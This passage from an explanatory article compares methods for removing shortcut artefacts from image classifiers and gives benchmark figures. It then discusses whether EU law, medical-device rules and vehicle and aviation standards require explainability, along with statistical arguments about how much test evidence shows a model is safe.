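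Kirichenko and colleagues introduced deep feature reweighting (DFR) in 2023. It retrains only the network's last layer, using a small set with the same number of images from each group. DFR assumes that the earlier layers already detect the right features and that the last layer merely gives the artefact too much weight.

P-ClArC and RR-ClArC also require artefact labels for at least some images. Developers rarely have such labels, and clustering heatmaps to obtain them often fails. CFKD does not need these labels, but somebody has to judge the images it generates.

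### How the methods compared

In April 2026, Delzer and Bender applied all five methods to the same faulty networks. They used nine versions of their five data sets. All but the follicle version had 1,000 training and validation images, and at least one group made up only 1% of them. In the main comparison, every method except CFKD received the true group labels. Each cell shows the average accuracy over the four groups, followed by the worst-group accuracy, both in per cent on test images. In the symmetric versions, both classes have a rare group, and in the asymmetric ones, only one does.

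| Version | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red squares, symmetric | 51.1, 1.8 | 52.1, 4.8 | 61.3, 50.3 | 78.6, 37.3 | 79.6, 53.6 | 94.5, 88.3 |
| Red squares, asymmetric | 68.1, 12.0 | 73.9, 50.0 | 77.1, 58.8 | 85.2, 63.0 | 92.4, 81.0 | 91.5, 78.0 |
| Smiling faces, symmetric | 51.3, 7.3 | 57.5, 34.1 | 56.3, 4.8 | 65.9, 27.6 | 68.7, 32.6 | 79.6, 51.2 |
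| Smiling faces, asymmetric | 59.4, 1.0 | 58.2, 1.5 | 64.0, 42.7 | 65.6, 14.3 | 80.5, 65.4 | 86.6, 84.4 |
| Blond hair, symmetric | 72.7, 38.2 | 73.1, 35.8 | 73.0, 39.4 | 74.4, 38.8 | 74.5, 55.8 | 79.1, 52.1 |
| Blond hair, asymmetric | 76.2, 40.6 | 76.9, 41.8 | 77.2, 43.0 | 77.1, 55.8 | 78.6, 66.1 | 87.2, 67.9 |
| Tissue, symmetric | 55.3, 9.2 | 63.2, 23.0 | 72.6, 53.9 | 72.1, 62.6 | 81.3, 68.7 | 78.7, 45.9 |
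| Tissue, asymmetric | 75.4, 42.1 | 81.8, 60.5 | 81.0, 75.6 | 81.5, 65.3 | 75.1, 54.9 | 75.4, 36.2 |
| Ovarian follicles | 72.5, 48.1 | 82.7, 70.8 | 79.2, 66.7 | 76.6, 66.7 | 79.8, 66.7 | 83.9, 66.7 |

CFKD had the best average accuracy in six of the nine versions. Its largest gain was on the symmetric squares, from 51.1% to 94.5%. Its lead was smaller on worst-group accuracy, where it came first in four versions and RR-ClArC in three. Even after the best correction, the model was right only about half the time on the worst group in the symmetric smiling faces.

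On the asymmetric tissue images, CFKD left average accuracy at 75.4% and reduced worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%. Delzer and Bender could not find out why. The generated images looked plausible to them, but without a pathologist's knowledge they could not judge whether a changed image still showed cancer. P-ClArC and Group DRO improved average accuracy in every version, but neither ever achieved the best average.

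When Delzer and Bender replaced the true group labels with labels from clustered heatmaps, the results usually got worse. RR-ClArC's average on the follicles fell to 68.8%, below that of the uncorrected network.

### Why the ranking is uncertain

Bender was first author on the 2023 paper that introduced CFKD, and both of the comparison's authors also worked on the 2025 paper. Many of the comparison's figures are identical to those in the 2025 paper, so it does not independently confirm them. The DFR figures differ, however. DFR's average for the symmetric tissue images is 71.9% in the 2025 paper but 63.2% in the comparison, and its average for the follicles is 73.3% in the 2025 paper but 82.7% in the comparison. These differences are larger than many of the gaps between methods in the table.

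In the comparison, CFKD's teacher was a second network instead of an expert, and it was trained on data in which the artefact had no relation to the class. A developer who had such data could train the final model on it. The results therefore show what CFKD can do with a very good teacher. The program also generated four changed images for each original, so a human teacher would have had to judge about 4,000 images for most versions. In the 2025 paper, Bender and colleagues tested a human teacher only on the squares, where judging brightness takes no expertise, and the model improved.

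DFR, by contrast, was at a disadvantage. Its developers recommend retraining the last layer on images the network has not seen, but Delzer and Bender reused training images so that every method would have the same data. In most versions this left DFR with 32 images, eight per group. The network had usually memorised them already, so there was almost no error left to correct. With the follicles, DFR had 93 images per group and the network still misclassified some of them, and DFR ranked second by average score and first by worst-group score. Group DRO normally trains a network from the start, but Delzer and Bender used it to repair one that was already trained.

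Choosing the best version of each corrected model was unreliable too, because most validation sets had only two images in each rare group. Suppose a developer tries 20 settings, and each resulting model is right for half of the images in one rare group. Each model then has a 25% chance of classifying both validation images correctly, and if the models' errors are independent, the chance that at least one does so is over 99%. This mainly affects methods with many settings to tune, such as P-ClArC and RR-ClArC. Even for the follicles, whose rare groups had more than two validation images, the selected P-ClArC model averaged 76.6% on the test images, although changing one setting would have given 81.1%.

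Despite these problems, the comparison is good evidence that a correction can greatly reduce reliance on a simple artefact even when very few images contradict it. It is much weaker evidence that explanation-based methods are better in general, especially for developers who have hundreds of images from each group.

### When removal does harm

A network may not represent an artefact separately from the features it should use. For example, Pahde and colleagues note that a network for skin lesions might represent a lesion's colours together with natural variation in skin tone. Removing one would then distort the other.

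The same can happen with the marker and lung opacity. Suppose the estimated direction of the marker is (0.8, 0.6) instead of (1, 0), and that films without the marker average zero along it. A film with obvious opacity but no marker has activations (0, 5). P-ClArC changes them to (−2.4, 3.2), so the film loses more than a third of its opacity signal.

*Reactive Model Correction* (2024) proposes applying the correction to an image only when some condition holds, for instance when an attribution shows that the artefact was relevant to the output. A film without the marker would then keep its full opacity signal. This limits the damage the correction does, but it depends on the attribution being right for that image.

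Removing a feature can also harm a model that was using it properly, for example to adjust a measurement for the patient's sex. The developer therefore has to establish that a feature is an artefact before choosing how to remove it.

A model may also switch to a second artefact when it can no longer use the first. Ross and colleagues showed this with small artificial images that a network could classify by either of two rules, one based on the corners and one on the top row. The network always learned the corner rule. When they penalised reliance on the corners, it learned the top-row rule and remained accurate. In a hospital, a model might switch from a scanner's marker to its contrast, and accuracy on the hospital's own films would not reveal the change.

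Ross and colleagues also use this switching deliberately. They train a model, penalise the pixels with the largest gradients, and train another, repeating the process to give an expert several models to choose from. With the digits, the second model recovered normal accuracy even though nobody had marked the grey squares, but some models in later rounds began to use the squares again.

Correcting several artefacts at once is difficult for methods based on group labels. With two classes and k artefacts, each present or absent, there are 2ᵏ⁺¹ groups. Three artefacts therefore produce 16 groups, some of which may contain no images. Bender and colleagues argue that CFKD avoids this problem because its generator can change a different feature each time. They found that it improved models even when the known artefact was unrelated to the class, and suggest that it had removed unknown artefacts.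 However, the teacher had learned from additional data, which could also explain the improvement. Delzer and Bender measured only one artefact per data set, so their comparison does not show whether CFKD can correct several at once.

### When to collect better data

Correcting an existing model is attractive when new data are expensive or the disease is rare. Dreyer and colleagues also note that cleaning a data set takes a lot of work, can leave fewer images, and requires retraining the model from scratch.

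But a developer needs images from the rare groups anyway, to test whether a correction has worked. With two images, the measured accuracy of a group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. With 100 images, its standard error is at most five percentage points. If a group makes up 1% of a hospital's films, collecting 100 more examples at random would take about 10,000 films. Seeking out the missing combinations directly takes far fewer, for example by using the portable scanner for 100 patients who already need an X-ray. The same approach can supply training images, and unlike a generated image, a new film shows a real patient whose diagnosis doctors can check by other means.

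New data are essential when the existing records lack information the model needs. With Caruana and colleagues' pneumonia data, for example, penalising the asthma feature would stop the model from treating asthma as protective, but the model still could not learn how dangerous pneumonia is for asthma patients who do not receive intensive care. None of these methods can repair a model trained on the wrong label, such as the algorithm that predicted the cost of patients' care instead of their needs.

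## Whether explanation is required in safety-critical systems

After a developer corrects a model, other people still have to decide whether to let it influence how patients are treated or where a car drives. Many of them say that such a model must be explainable, but they may mean that the law requires explanation, that technical standards require it, or that nobody can show a system is safe without it. Reading the laws and standards mostly settles the first two claims. The third is a question of statistics and engineering, and its answer doesn't depend on what the law requires.

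### What European Union law requires

The main duties in the EU's AI Act apply to systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 13, the provider, usually the company that develops the system, must make it transparent enough for deployers, such as hospitals that use it, to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately" (European Commission, *Article 13*, wording as of 27 July 2026). The provider must also supply instructions that state the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks and, "where applicable", its ability to provide information that helps explain its output.

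The article does not require a provider to prove that the model relies on causes of the outcome, or even on medically relevant features. Suppose the instructions for the invented hospital's model state that its output is a probability of pneumonia, that it was right for 98% of test films, and that a radiologist should confirm every result. A deployer could interpret the output correctly without learning that it depends on the word "PORTABLE".

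The article does cover artefacts that the provider knows about, because the instructions must describe known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect accuracy. If the provider has found that removing the marker changes the output, for example, the instructions must warn that accuracy may differ at a hospital that uses its portable scanner differently. A provider that never looks for artefacts has less to disclose, but it must still describe the circumstances it could have foreseen.

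Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. The overseers must be able to interpret the output correctly and to disregard or override it. The AAI Institute's engineering guide, *Transparency and Provision of Information*, lists explainability techniques among the ways to meet Article 13. These techniques can help, but a heatmap may make an output easier to interpret without showing whether the highlighted feature is relevant to the disease.

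The European Commission's *Article 86* gives people affected by a decision the right to ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only to systems listed in Annex III of the Act, in areas such as employment, education and credit, and not to those used in critical infrastructure. A bank could probably comply by telling an applicant that a model's risk score led to the refusal and that a short credit history was the main reason for the score. It would not have to show that a short credit history causes people to default.

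The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that these explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. According to a commentary from AlgoSoc, the article is likely to have limited practical effect, partly because the EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, already contains an equivalent right. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues point out in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) that the regulation does not specify how complete the explanation must be.

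Providers do not have to comply with Articles 13 and 14 yet. Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* reports that an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for those covered by the product laws in Annex I. The National Law Review lists medical devices among the products with the later date. The right to an explanation has an earlier date, 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*.

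An X-ray model regulated as a medical device comes under Annex I, so a patient could not normally use Article 86 to ask why it flagged pneumonia. Cars and aircraft are in a separate part of Annex I, where the requirements of Articles 13 and 14 can apply only through the EU's vehicle and aviation rules.

### Medical-device rules

Medical-device rules concentrate on evidence that a product works. *Explainability and causability in digital pathology* (Plass, Kargl and colleagues, 2023) describes the EU regulation on in vitro diagnostic devices, which covers software that analyses images of tissue samples. Manufacturers must show that the software's output has a proven link to the patient's condition (scientific validity), that the software is accurate over its whole intended range of use, and that it performs well when medical staff use it.

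Plass and colleagues argue that no one can demonstrate the scientific validity of a black box, a model too complex for people to follow. This is their interpretation of the regulation, and their examples support a weaker conclusion. One example is a program that measures the percentage of tumour cells that stain for Ki-67, an indicator of how fast cells are multiplying. Scientists have already validated Ki-67, so the manufacturer only has to show that the program counts stained cells. It can do so by marking each cell on the image for a pathologist, who can check the marks without knowing how the program recognises a cell.

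The other example is a program that predicts survival from colorectal cancer. Experts who analysed its results found that its high-risk cases typically had small groups of tumour cells close to fat cells. Plass and colleagues say the manufacturer would still need independent studies to show that this feature is correlated with survival. The explanation suggested what to study, but the evidence would have to come from patients. A study could also test whether the program's output predicts survival, without anyone identifying the feature.

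Their case is stronger for testing accuracy, where they recommend using explanation methods to detect shortcuts and find out why a program fails on certain images. They also want the test images to cover every kind of scanner, stain and patient group the program is intended for.

In radiotherapy, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has mostly cleared products with narrow tasks. Zhu, Gou and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in radiation oncology*, give the example of outlining organs on a scan. Developers can measure performance on such a task objectively, and a clinician can see whether an outline is wrong without knowing how the program drew it. Zhu and colleagues recommend heatmaps, counterfactual tests and expert review to catch shortcuts, but as good practice for developers rather than a condition of clearance.

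American law comes closest to requiring explanation in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, which exempts some decision-support software from being classed as a medical device if, among other conditions, clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Software that analyses medical images cannot use this exemption. A black-box X-ray model is therefore legal in principle, but its manufacturer has to satisfy the FDA that it is safe and effective.

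### Standards for aircraft and cars

Certification is a third party's written assurance that a product meets specified requirements. The older standards were written for programs whose rules people wrote. In machine learning, a training algorithm derives the rules from data, so Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021), in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, consider most of these standards inapplicable. ISO 26262, for example, covers malfunctions in a car's electronics. A driving model that brakes only when the brake light is on has not malfunctioned, because it does what it learned. ISO 21448 is more relevant because it covers hazards that arise without any fault. Tambon and colleagues describe the problem as an algorithm that works as its developers trained it but not as they intended. They note that the standard sets no strict criteria for the weaknesses of machine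 learning.

Tambon and colleagues reviewed 217 papers from 2015 to 2020 and found no method for certifying machine learning software. The papers covered six main topics, including explainability, robustness and uncertainty, and researchers mostly studied them separately.

Tambon and colleagues describe a proposal from the American aviation authority to replace detailed checklists with three properties. The specified behaviour must be what people want (intent), the system must implement it correctly (correctness), and any part of the system that the specification does not call for must have no unacceptable effect on safety (acceptability). A shortcut is clearly something the specification does not call for. To show acceptability, a developer would therefore need to know what a network relies on, which is much harder than checking a program for unnecessary lines. Tambon and colleagues say the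 proposal lacks clear criteria and that few people seem to have adopted it.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper on machine learning distinguishes explanations for developers and investigators from explanations for the people who operate a system. ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles published in December 2024, calls for developers to provide an assurance argument, a reasoned case that their evidence supports their safety claims. The concept paper is guidance, and an ISO specification is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding.

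Delseny and colleagues, whose group included engineers from Airbus, Renault and the French railways, set out what explanations could contribute to certification. A precise and correct explanation would help the certifying authority assess a system, but they warn that nobody can guarantee to produce one and that methods for proving an explanation correct are lacking. What other people need depends on how much the system does by itself:

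| How the system works | Who needs an explanation | What it should convey |
|---|---|---|
| It acts without human intervention | Investigators and developers, after an accident | The cause of the failure, and the other situations in which it could recur |
| It hands control to an operator when it cannot cope | The operator | Why control is changing hands, and what the operator can do |
| A doctor reviews its diagnosis | The doctor | Why it chose this diagnosis over the alternatives |
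| A driver monitors it and can take over | The driver | Which object on the road led to the decision |

Operators who suddenly have to take control do not need to understand the model's internal logic, and Delseny and colleagues think that such detail could even be counterproductive because the operators have so little time. A driver also needs a quick explanation more than a complete one. Of these explanations, only the one for the certification authority would help to reveal an artefact before the system is in use. Delseny and colleagues leave open whether certification needs explainability, and how much.

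### What ten test cases can show

Suppose a model makes no errors on 1,000 test cases. If its true failure rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is compatible with this result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance equal to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 1,000 cases, this gives about 0.3%. But if 990 of the cases contain an artefact and only 10 lack it, then for cases without the artefact, n is 10 and p is about 26%. The figure of 0.3% holds only where the artefact is as common as it was in the test. At a hospital where half the cases lack the artefact, the model could be wrong for 13% of all patients without the test having revealed the problem.

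The table shows how many artefact-free cases a developer would need. The last column applies if 1% of cases lack the artefact and the developer collects cases at random.

| Cases without the artefact, all correct | Highest compatible failure rate | Total cases to collect |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 1,000 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 3,000 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 10,000 |
| 299 | 1.0% | 29,900 |

Ten correct results are evidence that a model does not rely heavily on a shortcut. A model that failed in half of such cases would have only a 0.1% chance of getting all ten right, but one that failed in a fifth would have an 11% chance, which is too high to ignore when an error could kill someone.

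Evidence about what the model relies on could fill part of this gap in a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer could remove the artefact from the other 990 cases and rerun the model. If no output changes, the same formula implies that removing the artefact changes the output in at most 0.3% of such cases. Since the model was right about all the originals, it should also rarely fail when the artefact is missing.

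That conclusion depends on the edited cases resembling real ones. The edit must remove all the information the artefact carried without otherwise affecting the model's output. In Zech and colleagues' X-rays, for example, a network could recognise the hospital from most regions of the film. Real patients without the artefact may also differ from those with it in other ways, such as being less ill.

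A rough calculation shows how much such doubts matter. Suppose the developer initially considers two possibilities equally likely: the model fails in 20% of cases without the artefact, or it ignores the artefact and almost never fails. After ten correct results on cases without the artefact, the probability that it fails in 20% of them is about 10%. The removal test then finds no changes, but the developer thinks there is a 20% chance that the test would miss the problem, because the same information remains elsewhere in the image. The test result therefore lowers the probability to about 2%. Editing another 10,000 films in the same way would barely lower it further, because they would all have the same flaw. Different evidence, such as results from 100 real cases without the artefact, would help more.

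Somebody first has to suspect the artefact. Heatmaps and clustering can suggest candidates, although they often miss artefacts that researchers have planted. A search that finds nothing is therefore weak support for a safety case.

Developers can sometimes show that a system is safe without explaining its predictions. For a known artefact, they can collect 299 real cases that lack it. For unknown artefacts, a large random sample from the place of use gives a valid estimate of the overall failure rate, as long as conditions there stay the same. Developers can also limit the conditions in which a system operates. Delseny and colleagues describe monitors that detect inputs unlike the training data and pass control to a person or a simpler backup system, though these monitors are still a subject of research. Evidence of what a model relies on matters most where developers cannot collect the missing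 cases because they are too rare or dangerous, such as a child running in front of a car at night.

### Validation instead of explanation

Some researchers would put the effort into testing models rather than explaining them. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine has long used treatments whose mechanism nobody understood, and that careful evidence of accuracy and reliability matters more than an explanation. In 2021 Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues wrote that current methods offer only a false hope of explaining individual medical decisions, and recommended rigorous validation.

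Afroogh and colleagues take a similar view. They cite acetaminophen (paracetamol), which doctors have used safely for decades based on clinical testing, although its mechanism is still not fully understood. They want qualified experts to check a system's outputs against real outcomes and certify it. Users would then rely on the certificate, much as patients rely on doctors without knowing pharmacology. Research into how the models work would continue separately.

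They also argue that explanations can do harm. In a study they cite, 457 clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure. A biased AI system with explanations reduced their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations did not help them recognise the bias. The explanations were therefore not an adequate safeguard, but the figure combines their effect with that of the biased outputs, so it does not show that they reduced accuracy further. In other research that Afroogh and colleagues cite, people trusted placebo explanations, which contained no useful information, about as much as genuine ones.

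Even a correct explanation may not help with the decision. A radiologist who has found a lesion on a mammogram has to decide whether to order a biopsy. As Afroogh and colleagues point out, a good heatmap would only highlight the lesion the radiologist has already seen.

Independent testing has exposed serious problems in models without any explanation of their predictions. Zhu and colleagues describe a widely used model from the company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked promising in development, but in independent tests at hospitals it missed many cases and raised too many false alarms. They blame the failure largely on training the model on past billing codes instead of clinical definitions of when sepsis begins. An attribution would have described how the model predicted those codes, but it would not have shown whether the codes were a good label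 for sepsis.

The comparison with drugs supports validating a model in a randomised trial better than it supports validating it on stored data. Researchers in a drug trial assign the drug at random, so they can measure its effect on patients. A test on stored X-rays measures only how often the model's output agrees with the label. A trial that randomly assigns doctors to work with or without the model would be a closer equivalent. However, a tablet contains the same substance in every hospital, whereas the link between a marker and pneumonia depends on how each hospital uses its scanners. A successful trial of a model in one hospital is therefore weaker evidence about the next hospital than a successful drug trial would be.

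Afroogh and colleagues also argue for a narrower position than their paper's title suggests. They criticise explanations that developers add to complex models to win users' trust. They exclude models that people can understand directly from this criticism, and they accept that explanation tools help developers find faults. Their argument is therefore compatible with using attributions to look for artefacts, provided that somebody then tests any suspected artefacts.

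### When a tested system does not help

A system can pass its tests and still bring no benefit if people do not act on its output. *To explain or not to explain?* (Amann, Vetter and colleagues, 2022) discusses a system in Copenhagen that listens to emergency calls and alerts the dispatcher when it detects a cardiac arrest. Dispatchers recognise about 75% of cardiac arrests on their own. On past recordings, the system detected more of them, and faster. But in a randomised trial, dispatchers who received its alerts did not recognise significantly more cardiac arrests than those without them, because they rarely acted on the alerts adequately.

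Amann and colleagues, two of whom initiated the system, suggest that dispatchers did not trust it, perhaps because it raised many false alarms and gave no reasons for its alerts. Fewer than 1% of calls concern a cardiac arrest, so even an accurate system's alerts would often be wrong. For example, if 100 of 10,000 calls are cardiac arrests, and the system detects 85 of them but also flags 2% of the other calls, it raises 198 false alarms. Only 30% of its alerts are then correct, so it is reasonable for a dispatcher to doubt them.

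Without an explanation, the dispatcher can only follow an alert or ignore it. Amann and colleagues argue that such a system drives the decision rather than supporting it. Highlighting the words that triggered an alert might let the dispatcher judge whether the alert makes sense. Nobody had tested this, and the explanation would need validation too, since plausible words that had little to do with the output might reassure a dispatcher. Amann and colleagues also accept that patients might do better if dispatchers followed the system in most cases.

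They conclude that the need for explanation depends on the task, the users and the time available, and they advise against making it a general legal requirement. The trial supports part of this conclusion. It shows that testing a model on its own is not enough when a person makes the final decision, but it does not show that an explanation would have solved the problem.

### Causal understanding and interpretable models

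Holzinger, Langs and colleagues (2019) argue in *Causability and explainability of artificial intelligence in medicine* that a list of influential features is not enough. They define explainability as a system's ability to highlight the parts of the input or model that contributed to an output. They define causability as how well an explanation helps a human expert understand causes in a particular setting, judged by whether it works, how much effort it takes and how satisfied the expert is. They modelled causability on usability, which measures how well people can use a product.

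A heatmap that highlights "PORTABLE" has explainability in this sense, but little causability if the radiologist cannot tell whether the word reflects the disease, the ward or the scanner. Plass and colleagues suggest interactive programs that let a pathologist ask "what if" questions. With such a program, a radiologist could remove the word, see the model's output fall and learn that the word had influenced it. To understand why the word is associated with pneumonia, the radiologist would still have to know how the hospital chooses which scanner to use.

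Holzinger and colleagues acknowledge that measuring the causability of a machine's explanation requires a causal model, or some way of relating the machine's output to one, and that most machine learning provides neither. They also note that human experts cannot always explain their own decisions. Their definition of causability includes satisfaction, which is risky because people can be satisfied with a placebo explanation. It would be safer to measure whether experts can correctly predict how changing the input changes the output, much as Colin and colleagues asked participants to predict a model's outputs.

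The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin rejects explanations of black boxes for a different reason. In 2019 she argued that people making high-stakes decisions should instead use interpretable models, such as short lists of rules or additive scores, whose calculations a person can follow. No explanation of a black box can be completely faithful, because one that reproduced everything the model computes could replace it. The explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and users cannot tell which. Afroogh and colleagues cite a criminal justice example in which an explanation suggested that a model depended on race when it probably depended on age, which was correlated with race in the data.

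Rudin's argument applies most directly to explanations that approximate a model with a simpler one, as LIME does. Removing a marker from a film and running the model again involves no such approximation, so the result is correct, but only for the model and edited film tested.

The usual objection to interpretable models is that they are less accurate. Holzinger and colleagues see an inherent tension between accuracy and explainability. Rudin replies that for tabular data with meaningful features, the difference in accuracy is often small or absent. Caruana and colleagues' pneumonia model illustrates her point. Its readable curves let doctors notice that asthma appeared to be protective, though such curves do not expose every surrogate.

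Images are harder because a single pixel has no meaning a doctor could check. Rudin and others have built networks that compare parts of an image with learned examples and base the output on the similarities. A developer could then see if one of the examples was a scanner's marker. Even so, Amann and colleagues report doubts about whether any model remains interpretable once it has many or complicated features.

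Rudin proposed a rule against using a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. Amann and colleagues advise against banning types of algorithm in advance. The effect of Rudin's rule would depend on how regulators measured performance. If the test films contained the "PORTABLE" marker, a network that relied on it could outperform an interpretable model based on signs in the lungs, and the rule would permit the network. To prevent this, regulators would have to compare the two models on cases where the marker does not match the label.
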